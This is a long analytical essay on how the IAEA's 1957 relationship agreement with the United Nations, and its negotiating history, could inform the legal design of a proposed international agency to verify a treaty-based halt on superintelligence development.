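# The IAEA's relationship agreement with the United Nations as a template for an AI halt agency

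## The 1957 agreement and the proposal for an AI halt agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or the Agency) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, combine accounting, monitoring and inspections. In 1957 the Agency and the United Nations concluded a relationship agreement, a treaty that sets out how they deal with each other. Under the agreement, the Agency keeps its autonomy, reports each year to the UN General Assembly, and must tell the Security Council and the General Assembly when a state breaks its safeguards obligations.

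Several recent draft treaties would create a comparable body for artificial intelligence. This halt agency would verify and help enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. One such draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Much of the draft is taken from nuclear arms control. Any halt agency would have to define its relationship with the United Nations, and its drafters could learn from almost seventy years of practice under the 1957 agreement.

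### The organs on both sides

Every UN member state has one vote in the General Assembly, which can debate any matter within the UN Charter but for the most part can only make recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members and the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under Chapter VII of the Charter it can order sanctions or authorize force, and those decisions bind all UN members. Five states are permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and each can veto decisions on substance.

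The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, on the Security Council's recommendation, so the Council's permanent members can veto candidates for this office too. In the ninth informal poll of the late 2026 contest, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica won ten of the fifteen votes, one more than a recommendation requires. However, two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, and Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026) pointed out that the same two votes in a formal ballot would end her candidacy. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, came second, with three permanent members opposed.

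The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, gives the Agency three organs. All member states meet once a year in the General Conference, with one vote each. The Conference approves the budget and any agreement with the United Nations, and it elects 22 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board fills the remaining seats with the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced state in any of the eight world regions that has none of those ten.

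The Board carries out the Agency's functions and decides whether a state has breached its safeguards obligations (non-compliance). It decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, and no member has a veto. The Board can therefore find a state in non-compliance over the objection of a permanent member of the Security Council, but that member can still veto action by the Council when it receives the finding.

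The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The Director General runs the staff under the Board's control, and neither the Director General nor the staff may take instructions from outside the Agency. The relationship agreement entitles the UN Secretary-General to attend sessions of the Board and the General Conference without a vote. The Director General has a similar right in the General Assembly's committees but may attend Security Council meetings only by invitation.

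### Four instruments that are easy to confuse

Nuclear inspections rest on several legal texts with different parties. The Statute, a treaty among states, created the Agency and gives it its powers, including the power to run safeguards. Article III limits safeguards to materials and equipment that the Agency supplies or supervises, and to cases where a state or the parties to an arrangement ask for them. A country that joins the Agency therefore does not automatically have to accept inspections of its reactors.

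The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, sets out the wider obligations. Its nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and its other parties promise not to acquire them and to accept the Agency's safeguards. Scher and colleagues count 191 parties.

A safeguards agreement is a treaty between the Agency and one state, or sometimes a group of states, on what the Agency inspects and how. The NPT leaves those details to such agreements, but a safeguards agreement does not require NPT membership. Taiwan, for example, is not a party to the NPT but admits the Agency's inspectors under a three-way agreement with the Agency and the United States.

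The relationship agreement binds only its two parties, the United Nations and the Agency, so no state can violate it. A government that hides plutonium breaks its safeguards agreement, and also the NPT if it has joined that treaty. The relationship agreement governs what the Agency must then report to the United Nations.

Scher and colleagues write that the executive council in their proposal "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", but the NPT has no board. The Board belongs to the IAEA, and the Statute that provides for it took effect thirteen years before the NPT did. A footnote in the same paper distinguishes the two treaties correctly, so this is a wording error, but the distinction matters for the design of an AI agency. In the nuclear case, the ban and the inspecting body rest on separate treaties with separate memberships. Scher and colleagues put the ban, the body and the inspection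 rules into one text, though they expect that real negotiators would split them up.

The Statute made the Agency autonomous, though people often mistakenly credit the relationship agreement. Representatives of 81 states adopted the Statute unanimously on 23 October 1956 at a conference at UN headquarters, and it came into force on 29 July 1957, once 18 states had ratified it. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* dates the Agency's beginning as an autonomous organization to that day. The relationship agreement took effect 108 days later. The United Nations "recognizes" in Article I of the agreement that the Agency "will function under its Statute as an autonomous international organization".

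Because the Agency's powers come from its member states, ending the relationship agreement would leave the Agency and its inspections in place. Changing those powers requires amending the Statute, which takes a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and acceptance by two-thirds of all members. States have completed that procedure three times, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page, and each time they amended only the article on the Board's composition. A halt agency would likewise have to get its powers, including any right to inspect, from its founding treaty, because a later agreement with the United Nations could not supply them.

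### The agreement in outline

The Statute authorized the Board of Governors, with the General Conference's approval, to conclude an agreement with the United Nations, and required any such agreement to cover the Agency's reports and its consideration of UN resolutions. After negotiations in the first half of 1957, the General Conference approved the text on 23 October in the resolution *Relationship Agreement between the Agency and the United Nations* (1957). The UN General Assembly approved it on 14 November in resolution 1145, published in *Resolutions Adopted without Reference to a Committee* (1957), and the agreement came into force that day. Its 24 articles, which the IAEA reprinted in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959), are grouped by function below.

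| Function | Articles | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Status | I, X, XXII–XXIV | The UN recognizes the Agency's autonomy; the Agency recognizes the UN's responsibility for peace and security. The Agency may seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. Amendments need the approval of both organizations. |
| Reports | III, IV | The Agency reports to the General Assembly at each regular session, to the Security Council when appropriate, and to both on any case of non-compliance. The Secretary-General reports on relations between the two organizations. |
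| Resolutions | V, VII, VIII | The Agency must consider UN resolutions that concern it and, on request, report on any action taken. Each organization may attend certain meetings of the other without a vote and propose agenda items. |
| Information | II, VI | The two exchange information and documents, but each may withhold what would breach a confidence, subject to Article IX. |
| Security Council | IX | The Agency gives the Council, at its request, the information and assistance it requires to maintain or restore peace. |
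| Administration | XI–XXI | The two coordinate their work and cooperate on budgets, statistics, technical assistance, staff terms, travel documents and agreements with other bodies. |

Nearly half the articles deal with administrative matters. The politically important ones are Articles I, II, III, V and IX. Of these, Article IX goes furthest beyond the Statute's requirements for the agreement, because it obliges the IAEA to assist the Security Council on request. Those requirements mention reports and resolutions but no such duty.

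### What a halt agency would do

Scher and colleagues fear that companies will build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop that development, possibly for decades, with a technical body to verify the halt. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and they call their numerical limits best guesses that need further study.

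The halt agency's first job would be to count chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium. Training the most capable AI systems takes thousands of specialized processors, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML builds. The agency would help states find existing chips and would track new ones from the factory onward. States would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

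Monitoring the use of those chips requires a measure of how large a training run is. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, through a vast quantity of arithmetic. One step of that arithmetic, such as a single multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which a treaty forbids a run or requires monitoring. Scher and colleagues propose three:

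- Above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros), the draft forbids any training run.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, it forbids further training of a model that already exists.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, a run needs advance approval and monitoring.

The ban level is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times that level. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models using more than 10^25 FLOP each, beginning with GPT-4.

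The limit on chips and the limit on training support each other. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second at their rated half-precision speed. Someone training in secret on a cluster of this size, just small enough to escape monitoring, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or four years at half the rated speed. The protection is weaker for smaller runs. The same sixteen chips pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so for runs just above the monitoring level the agency would depend heavily on honest declarations and tips.

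The thresholds would also have to change over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training methods and lets the technical body revise the thresholds, subject to a veto by the leading states. Nuclear safeguards have no close equivalent to this problem, since the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall at anything like that rate.

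A threshold also means that inspectors don't have to prove what a developer intended. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could test for that safely, under the draft anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without authorization is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence. Inspectors have to establish only how large the run was, or that it used forbidden methods.

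Before a training run above 10^22 FLOP, the state concerned would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors at the facility would then approve or refuse the run, and the agency could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. To detect undeclared activity, the draft provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice examinations of suspected sites, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The participating governments would also keep watching each other with satellites and other intelligence tools.

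A state suspected of a violation would have five days to respond. If the coalition's governing council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Individual states could appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft would allow them to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility.

The Agency's own enforcement measures are much milder. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the Board calls on the state to remedy its noncompliance and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, and the General Conference can suspend the state's rights of membership. A government that built its program without the Agency's help has little to lose from these measures.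 The Security Council can impose stronger ones, but the United States and China, the two countries that lead the world in AI, can each veto them.

Time is also shorter in the AI case. The NPT has survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas Scher and colleagues hold that even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. A halt agency could count every chip and measure every training run correctly and still face the question the IAEA has faced since 1957 of who acts when it reports a violation.

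## What "autonomous, under the aegis of the United Nations" means

Article I of the relationship agreement defines the Agency's status in four paragraphs. In the first, the United Nations recognizes the Agency as the body responsible for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, "under the aegis of the United Nations as specified in this Agreement", while reserving its own rights and responsibilities in that field under the Charter. In the second, the UN recognizes the Agency's autonomy. In return, the Agency recognizes the UN's responsibilities for peace and security and for economic and social development. It also undertakes to respect the Charter's purposes and principles and to act in line with UN policies that further "safeguarded world-wide disarmament".

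Autonomy here means that the Agency's member states decide what it does, acting through its own organs. Nothing in the agreement lets a UN organ give it orders. "Aegis" means sponsorship or protection. The agreement does not define the word, but the phrase "as specified in this Agreement" ties it to the duties listed in the other articles, such as reporting, so "under the aegis" adds no duties of its own.

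The promise to follow UN disarmament policy limits the Agency's autonomy, and a halt agency's drafters should be careful about copying it. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted by consensus in March 2024, encourages states to spread safe AI systems for the sake of development. A halt agency that promised to conform to UN policies on AI in general could therefore be bound to a policy of wider access. The 1957 text avoids this kind of problem because it refers only to policies that further disarmament. A halt agency's agreement could similarly refer only to policies that further the halt.

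### Four kinds of standing

A subsidiary organ is a body that the General Assembly, the Security Council or another principal organ of the United Nations creates by resolution. It has no treaty of its own. One example is UNMOVIC, the commission that the Security Council set up in 1999 to inspect Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. When the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007, the inspectors had no other legal basis for continuing.

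A specialized agency, such as UNESCO or the World Health Organization (WHO), has its own founding treaty and member states, and a relationship agreement with the United Nations under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. Some other treaty organizations have no such agreement. The Brazilian-Argentine agency ABACC, for example, has inspected the two countries' nuclear material since the early 1990s and answers to their two governments.

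| Status | Who sets the mandate | Who sets the budget | Who decides on membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the UN | The parent organ, which can change or end it | The General Assembly, unless the parent organ arranges other funds | The parent organ |
| Specialized agency | Its member states, by treaty | Its member states; the General Assembly may comment on administrative spending | Its member states, under its own treaty |
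| IAEA | Its member states, by the Statute | The General Conference; the General Assembly may comment on administrative spending | The General Conference, on the Board's recommendation |
| Treaty body with no UN tie | The parties | The parties | The parties |

In the table, the subsidiary organ differs most from the other entries. On mandate, budget and membership, the IAEA differs little from a specialized agency. It differs more in its dealings with the UN's political organs, since it reports directly to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council.

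Membership rules can still give the United Nations indirect influence over an autonomous agency. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), two lawyers who had advised the American negotiators, pointed out in *Atoms for Peace* that only members of the United Nations or of a specialized agency could be founding members of the IAEA. In practice this shut out communist China, North Korea, East Germany, Outer Mongolia and the Viet Minh. States that joined later did not have to belong to the United Nations, but they needed the Board's recommendation and the General Conference's approval.

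Today the same rule would admit the United States and China to a halt agency as founders but exclude Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Beijing would probably oppose Taiwan's admission by the later route too. A halt agency would therefore need something like the IAEA's arrangement with Taiwan, which accepts inspectors without being a member.

### How the term "specialized agency" dropped out

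Governments disagreed early on about the IAEA's tie to the United Nations. Bechhoefer and Stein quote the chief American negotiator, Morehead Patterson, who listed it among the few points still in dispute, along with the Board's composition and the budget.

On 26 March 1956 the United States proposed ten principles for the future agreement, which the United Nations (1956) circulated to the Secretary-General's advisory committee on atomic energy. The Americans wanted an agreement like those of the existing specialized agencies. Under one principle, the United Nations would recognize the IAEA "as the specialized agency" for the tasks in its Statute. The same principle described the IAEA as an autonomous international organization, so the Americans proposed autonomy together with specialized-agency status rather than as an alternative to it. Their phrase about the Agency's "intergovernmental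 character and international responsibilities" passed almost unchanged into Article I.

The American paper conceded that the case had "certain unusual features". Some of its own principles, such as reporting to the Security Council and helping it keep the peace, did not fit a specialized agency well. Article 57 of the Charter describes specialized agencies as bodies with economic, social, cultural, educational, health and related responsibilities, and under Article 63 the Economic and Social Council concludes the agreements with them. An organization that would guard plutonium and report its diversion to the Security Council fitted that description only partly.

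This mismatch is the most likely legal reason for dropping the term, though the negotiating records show the result more clearly than the reasoning. At the advisory committee's meeting on 29 May 1957, India's delegate, Lall, recalled that the General Assembly had decided after long discussion to avoid the term (United Nations, *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting (Closed)*, 1957). He added that the Statute made clear that the Agency was not a specialized agency in the Charter's sense.

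The Soviet delegate, Emelyanov, gave a political reason for the wording. He said his government had consistently held that the Agency stood in "a much closer relationship" to the United Nations than the specialized agencies did, and that the drafters had chosen "under the aegis of the United Nations" to show this. Ralph Bunche, a UN Under-Secretary, agreed that the relationship was closer. He told the committee that afternoon that the General Assembly had specifically asked for this, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirty-First Meeting (Closed)* (1957).

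### What Canada and Hammarskjöld read into "aegis"

The committee had seven national members: Brazil, Canada, France, India, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, chaired it. Brazil's delegate, Carlos Bernardes, was also president of the Preparatory Commission, the group of 18 states preparing the Agency to open. He presented the commission's amendments.

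The word "aegis" came up in an argument over agendas. The draft of Article VIII required the Agency's agenda to include items that the United Nations proposed. Bernardes wanted the Agency only to "consider" them, because it had not yet written its rules of procedure. He also wanted the two organizations to have equal duties wherever possible. Bunche doubted that equality was necessary or sound.

Hammarskjöld replied that the specialized agencies had all accepted a formal obligation of this kind, and that the committee should return to the idea of an Agency under the UN's aegis. He took this to mean that the Agency should owe the United Nations at least as much as the specialized agencies did. The Canadian delegate, Mackay, went further, having no doubt that the phrase implied the "over-all authority of the United Nations". India and the United States sided with Hammarskjöld.

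The final Article VIII reflects this exchange. The Agency's Director General "shall include" UN proposals in a provisional agenda, whereas the Secretary-General only brings the Agency's proposals to the attention of the UN organ concerned. "Aegis" therefore has a small practical effect in this dispute. The United Nations can make the Agency's organs look at an item but cannot decide what they do about it.

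Mackay's reading therefore goes further than the agreement. He was speaking in a closed meeting about a phrase from the earlier statement of principles, and the text that both organizations approved gives the United Nations no general power to direct the Agency. Hammarskjöld headed the United Nations, whose authority was at issue. Some members of the Preparatory Commission had the opposite concern, that merely sending the Agency's budget to the General Assembly would reduce the Agency's autonomy, but the committee kept that clause.

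A halt agency's drafters should expect governments to disagree over any similar phrase in the same way. Those that want UN control will read authority into it, and those that don't will read it as a courtesy. The drafters can accept both readings as long as the operative articles settle who decides what.

### The fight over "primarily responsible"

The Preparatory Commission's version of Article I made the Agency "primarily responsible" for international work on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. UN officials immediately objected to the word "primarily". Hill, the Deputy Under-Secretary for Economic and Social Affairs, explained that the standard clause for specialized agencies carefully avoided defining their responsibilities, so that it would not add to or subtract from those in their constitutions. Agencies whose responsibilities overlapped could then divide the work case by case.

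Existing agencies had reasons to worry about the new body. The International Labour Organisation (ILO) feared that it would take over responsibility for the safety of workers who handled radioactive material. Bunche gave the example of school teaching about atomic energy, which he thought should be UNESCO's concern. He reported that a committee of the agencies' representatives in Geneva vigorously opposed the word, and he predicted that it would only irritate them.

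The United Kingdom defended "primarily" as accurate, since the Agency would have the main responsibility in the field but not the only one. Canada suggested that the word could even limit the Agency, because it left room for others. Bunche answered that the word would make the specialized agencies' atomic work secondary. The French delegate said that the Statute did not justify the word, but that it would usefully express the General Assembly's wish to centralize atomic research and technical work. The Americans offered to keep the word and add a clause protecting the specialized agencies' rights.

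Bernardes thought separate agreements between the Agency and each specialized agency could draw the boundaries later. Bunche objected that those agreements would follow the terms of the main agreement. Hammarskjöld noted that the majority wanted to keep the word and reserved his own position.

The majority did not get its way. On 24 June the advisory committee and the Preparatory Commission met jointly and approved the whole text except for "primarily". The United Nations' *Draft Relationship Agreement* (1957), which went to the General Assembly on 23 July, omits the word. Bernardes and Hammarskjöld settled the matter by exchanging letters and agreeing to state for the record that the Agency, established for the specific purpose of dealing with peaceful uses, "will have the leading position in this field". The IAEA printed this statement with the agreement.

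Both organizations took note of the letters when they approved the agreement, so the statement is good evidence of what they meant. But a "leading position" gives the Agency no power to stop another organization's program or overrule its standards. Accordingly, the Preparatory Commission wrote in the *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) that the Agency would "use its influence" to coordinate the many bodies already active and discourage duplication.

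The boundaries then developed much as Bernardes had suggested. On the day it approved the relationship agreement, the IAEA's General Conference adopted a resolution on the *Relationship of the Agency to the Specialized Agencies* (1957), after considering guiding principles for agreements with them. The IAEA's *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies* lists the agreements that followed, including those with UNESCO, the ILO, the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization.

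### Article X and the missing right to ask the Court

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) gives advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions, only to bodies that have the right to request them. Article 96 of the Charter gives that right to the General Assembly and the Security Council, and it lets the General Assembly authorize "other organs of the United Nations and specialized agencies". The IAEA was neither a UN organ nor a specialized agency. Its drafters had dropped the "specialized agency" label to express a closer relationship with the UN, but found that this seemed to leave the IAEA with fewer rights than the specialized agencies had.

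Stavropoulos, the UN's Legal Counsel, doubted that the General Assembly could authorize the Agency to request advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. He said that giving the Agency this power by other means might amount to rewriting the Charter, and that nobody could predict how the Court would react. India agreed that the Preparatory Commission's draft, which allowed such requests, was legally unsound. The Soviet Union supported the draft because it believed the Agency should never have lesser prerogatives than the specialized agencies.

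The American delegate, Wadsworth, suggested that the Agency might submit its own questions if it got the General Assembly's permission each time. Bernardes saw no logic in that restriction, arguing that if the General Assembly could lawfully authorize one request, it could authorize all future requests. Hammarskjöld objected that the Preparatory Commission's text departed from both the Charter and the principles the General Assembly had adopted, and that he was bound by both. The British delegate proposed replacing the words "in each case" with a reference to the Charter, so that the article would survive a later change to Article 96.

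Article X as adopted avoids the problem. It commits the United Nations to take "the necessary action" so that the Agency's two governing organs can seek opinions, without specifying that action. On the day it approved the agreement, the UN General Assembly passed resolution 1146, a general authorization for legal questions within the scope of the Agency's activities. The resolution recalls Article 96 but does not explain which of its two categories the Agency fits. Bernardes's argument prevailed in practice. The Court has never addressed Stavropoulos's doubt because the Agency has not used the authorization.

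Article X lets the IAEA seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, except on its own relations with the United Nations or the specialized agencies. If a halt agency accepted the same terms and the General Assembly claimed a say over its inspections, only the UN side could ask the Court for an opinion on the dispute.

Questions must also arise within the scope of the organization's own work. In 1996, after nearly three years, the Court refused to tell the WHO whether using nuclear weapons was lawful, because the WHO's task was to deal with the weapons' health effects, not their legality. The MIRI draft sets a five-day deadline for an accused state, so the Court would be too slow to help with an ongoing violation. It could help with lasting questions of interpretation, such as whether a new way of combining existing models counts as a training run.

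### Could a halt agency change a training threshold by itself?

An AI halt agency modelled on the IAEA could change its training threshold without UN approval, provided its founding treaty gave it that power. The closest nuclear counterpart to a training threshold is the definition of the materials that safeguards cover. The relevant article of the IAEA Statute, reproduced by Bechhoefer and Stein, lists plutonium-239, uranium-233, enriched uranium and any other fissionable material that the Board of Governors "shall from time to time determine". The Board can add a material without the consent of the General Assembly or the Security Council. The relationship agreement requires the Agency to consider UN resolutions that concern it, but not to ask for permission.

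The main obstacle to expanding the definition of nuclear material is that inspected states must consent. Under the standard text of NPT safeguards agreements, a material the Board adds after an agreement enters into force counts only once the state concerned accepts it. The Board has also used its power to add materials sparingly. In 1999 it considered neptunium and americium, two other elements that might be used in weapons, but settled for voluntary monitoring.

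Such caution would harm a halt agency much more. The estimate behind the MIRI proposal is that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to hold capability steady. If the limit went unrevised for two years, a developer could stay under it and still train a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The General Assembly passes most of its resolutions in one main session each autumn, so if every revision needed its approval, that step alone could take most of a year. Having each country accept revisions separately, as in the nuclear case, could take longer and would leave different limits in force in different places.

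IAEA status, specialized-agency status and having no UN tie work equally well for this purpose. A UN organ could overrule the number the halt agency sets only if the agency were a subsidiary organ. The MIRI draft, which gives the leading states a veto, leaves the UN no role in the decision.

Article I leaves the UN's own powers under the Charter intact. With an equivalent clause for AI, the agency would be autonomous, but the Security Council could still use Chapter VII to order a stricter limit than the agency's threshold, and the General Assembly could recommend a looser one.

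### The UN bodies already working on AI

Any halt agency would enter a field where several United Nations bodies already work, as the IAEA did in 1957. Two of them, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, are specialized agencies. The ITU manages the international use of radio frequencies, sets technical standards for telecommunications and runs an annual summit called AI for Good. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The United States gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

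The General Assembly created two newer bodies by resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members who serve in a personal capacity. It publishes an annual report that assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects but must not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other participants. The resolution scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

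None of these four bodies has a mandate to inspect data centers, count chips or forbid a training run. A halt agency should therefore have an easier start than the IAEA, whose proposed field covered all peaceful uses of atomic energy and overlapped with the work of half a dozen other bodies. The halt agency's drafters could describe its mandate as verifying the halt and leave education, ethics and telecommunications to the bodies that already handle them. If they claimed primary responsibility for AI as a whole, the ITU and UNESCO would have good reason to repeat the arguments that the ILO and UNESCO's defenders made in 1957.

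Some overlap would remain, and a vague statement that the agency has a leading position would not resolve it. Suppose the ITU published a standard for counting the FLOP in a training run, and the halt agency used a different method. A developer close to the limit could comply under one method and exceed the limit under the other. The founding treaty should therefore make the agency's method decisive for its inspections, whatever standards others publish.

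The Scientific Panel has a close nuclear counterpart. In 1955 the General Assembly set up a scientific committee to assess the effects of atomic radiation. At Emelyanov's suggestion, the relationship agreement's drafters named the committee as an example of the UN bodies the Agency could consult for expert advice. Under the final text of Article XI, the Agency consults such bodies through the Secretary-General and with his approval. A halt agency could use the Panel's findings on how quickly training becomes more efficient and still set the threshold itself. It would do better without the approval step, which would let the Secretary-General delay technical advice the agency needed quickly.

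Governments might instead consider giving the halt to an existing body. Hammarskjöld opposed a similar idea in 1958, when governments were discussing how to verify a ban on nuclear tests and someone suggested the IAEA. In a memorandum of 2 September, kept in his papers in the file *Nuclear Weapons Conference, Geneva 1958-61*, he called this "a serious mistake". He wrote that the Agency lacked the executive efficiency for the task, and that its spokesmen could find no better basis for it in the Statute than a duty to look after health and safety. He thought the World Meteorological Organization would be just as reasonable a choice, which to him proved that the approach was wrong.

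Hammarskjöld's objection about mandates applies at least as strongly to the ITU, which has experience with technical standards but not with policing its own members' most valuable industry. But he proposed a new executive body "fully integrated with the United Nations, although with a wide freedom of initiative", rather than another autonomous agency, because test monitoring had to fit into the UN's other work on disarmament. That argument is weaker for AI, since the UN has no AI inspection system that a halt agency would need to fit into. Integration would also bring back the main defect of a subsidiary organ, which is that the organ that created the halt agency could later change its threshold or close it.

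## How far United Nations resolutions bind the Agency

The relationship agreement gives the General Assembly four regular ways to influence the Agency. Under Article III.1(a), the Agency reports on its activities to each regular session. Article V requires it to consider any UN resolution that relates to it, and Article VIII lets the United Nations propose items for its agenda. Under Article XVI, the Agency sends its annual budget to the United Nations, and the Assembly may make recommendations only on "the administrative aspects".

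### What "consider" requires

Under Article V, the United Nations refers a resolution to the Agency with the accompanying records, and the Agency considers it. If the United Nations then asks, the Agency reports any action that it or its members took "in accordance with the Statute" as a result. The same procedure applies to resolutions of the UN's councils, including the Security Council, although the Security Council can also bind states directly under Chapter VII of the UN Charter.

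The duty to consider a resolution means that one of the Agency's organs must take it up and decide what, if anything, to do about it. The Agency may reject a resolution after debating it, but would breach the agreement by ignoring it. Because the article refers to "any action taken", the Agency may answer that it took none, and the article does not require it to give reasons.

The article also sets no deadline. The UN Secretariat's draft would have required the Agency to give resolutions "prompt consideration". The American delegate, Wadsworth, objected that a resolution might arrive when no organ of the Agency was in session. According to the UN minutes of the meeting on 29 May 1957, the committee agreed to add a separate sentence about acting with all possible promptness, but the final text has no such sentence. A halt agency would need an organ that could meet within days anyway, so its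 drafters could restore the requirement for prompt consideration with little added burden.

The same minutes give the legal reason Article VIII requires less of the Secretary-General than of the Agency. Hammarskjöld said the Charter did not allow him to promise the Agency's proposals a place on the Assembly's agenda, and that members had to be able to discuss an item before adopting it. The Agency kept some of the same freedom, because its duty covers only the provisional agenda, which its organs can change when they meet.

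The IAEA's *Annual Report 1 July 1971-30 June 1972* (1972) is an example of this routine. The Board's report to the General Conference also served as the report to the General Assembly, with a few paragraphs added on matters that interested the Assembly. The Assembly had asked for full information on safeguards under the NPT, including those at uranium enrichment plants, and the report supplied it. The Assembly had also asked the Agency to study a service for peaceful nuclear explosions, and the report briefly described the first steps.

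The Board was less accommodating when the Assembly's decisions concerned the Agency's own field. The Assembly had told the UN's scientific committee on radiation to pay more attention to peaceful nuclear energy, and the report noted "some concern" in the Board about this. On nuclear energy and the environment more generally, the Board repeated its view that "no new international machinery is required".

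Nobody had to give up much in these exchanges. Disputes over who could take part in the Agency put more pressure on it, because governments were then fighting over the same questions at the United Nations.

### China's seat in 1971

After the Chinese civil war, both the People's Republic in Beijing and the Republic of China, which had retreated to Taiwan in 1949, claimed to represent China. The Taipei government ratified the IAEA's Statute in 1957 and took China's place in the Agency. Fischer writes in *History of the IAEA* that the dispute came up at every General Conference. The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries wanted Beijing admitted, and a growing number of Western governments recognized the Beijing government.

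Taipei still held China's seat at the IAEA in the autumn of 1971. On 27 September, the General Conference elected "China" to represent the Far East on the Board until 1973, according to the IAEA's *Election of Members to the Board of Governors* (1971). On 25 October, the UN General Assembly (1971) adopted resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution recognized Beijing's representatives as the only lawful representatives of China and expelled Taipei's from the UN and "all the organizations related to it".

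The Assembly had power over representation in the United Nations but not in separate organizations. UN bodies such as UNICEF applied the resolution automatically from the day of the vote. The IAEA and the specialized agencies had to decide for themselves, and Fischer writes that for them the resolution counted as a recommendation. The Board followed it on 9 December, 45 days after the vote.

The decision changed who could speak for China, but it did not remove China from the Agency. The IAEA's (1972) list of members staying on the Board still included China. Beijing could have taken up its place at once, but it apparently chose not to because doing so would have implied that Taipei's ratification of the Statute had been lawful. Instead, it applied as a new member in September 1983 and joined on 1 January 1984.

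Article V required the Board only to consider the resolution. Most of the governments that voted in the Assembly also belonged to the Agency, and the Board might eventually have reached the same result without the resolution. The timing suggests, though, that the resolution had some influence of its own. The Agency's membership was much the same in December as in September, but in between the Assembly had settled the question for the United Nations. This evidence is limited, since the September election was not a direct vote on who represented China.

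The most likely explanation is that governments did not want to repeat the same dispute in every organization. In 1950, the Assembly had encouraged them to avoid this by recommending that the specialized agencies take its attitude on such questions into account. A resolution can have great influence in this way without binding anyone.

### The pressure to exclude South Africa

South Africa sat on the Board as the African member most advanced in atomic technology, including the production of uranium. Its seat was secure partly because the Agency treated Africa and the Middle East as one region, where the only credible alternative was Israel, which the Arab members would not accept. An amendment to the Statute that took effect in June 1973 separated the two regions, enlarged the Board from 25 members to 34, and gave developing countries a slim majority.

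In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review South Africa's seat. The Board gave it to Egypt in June 1977, by 19 votes to 13 with one abstention. Egypt had a small nuclear program and produced no uranium. The Board did not ask experts to weigh the evidence, as it had asked three to do in 1962 when Argentina and Brazil disputed the Latin American seat. Fischer calls the 1977 decision "patently political". The General Conference rejected the South African delegation's credentials in 1979, five years after the General Assembly had barred South Africa from its own sessions.

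Revulsion against apartheid explains these votes better than any duty to the United Nations does. Article V could not have required the Board to find that Egypt was more advanced than South Africa. The Agency acted once the 1973 amendment had given the states that opposed South Africa enough votes on the Board.

The General Assembly's direct requests had mixed results. In December 1982 it asked the Agency to stop helping South Africa's nuclear activities and to exclude the country from all technical working groups, and it renewed the appeal every year. In June 1987 the Board went further. After deciding that a simple majority was enough, it voted 22 to 12, with one abstention, to recommend suspending South Africa's rights of membership.

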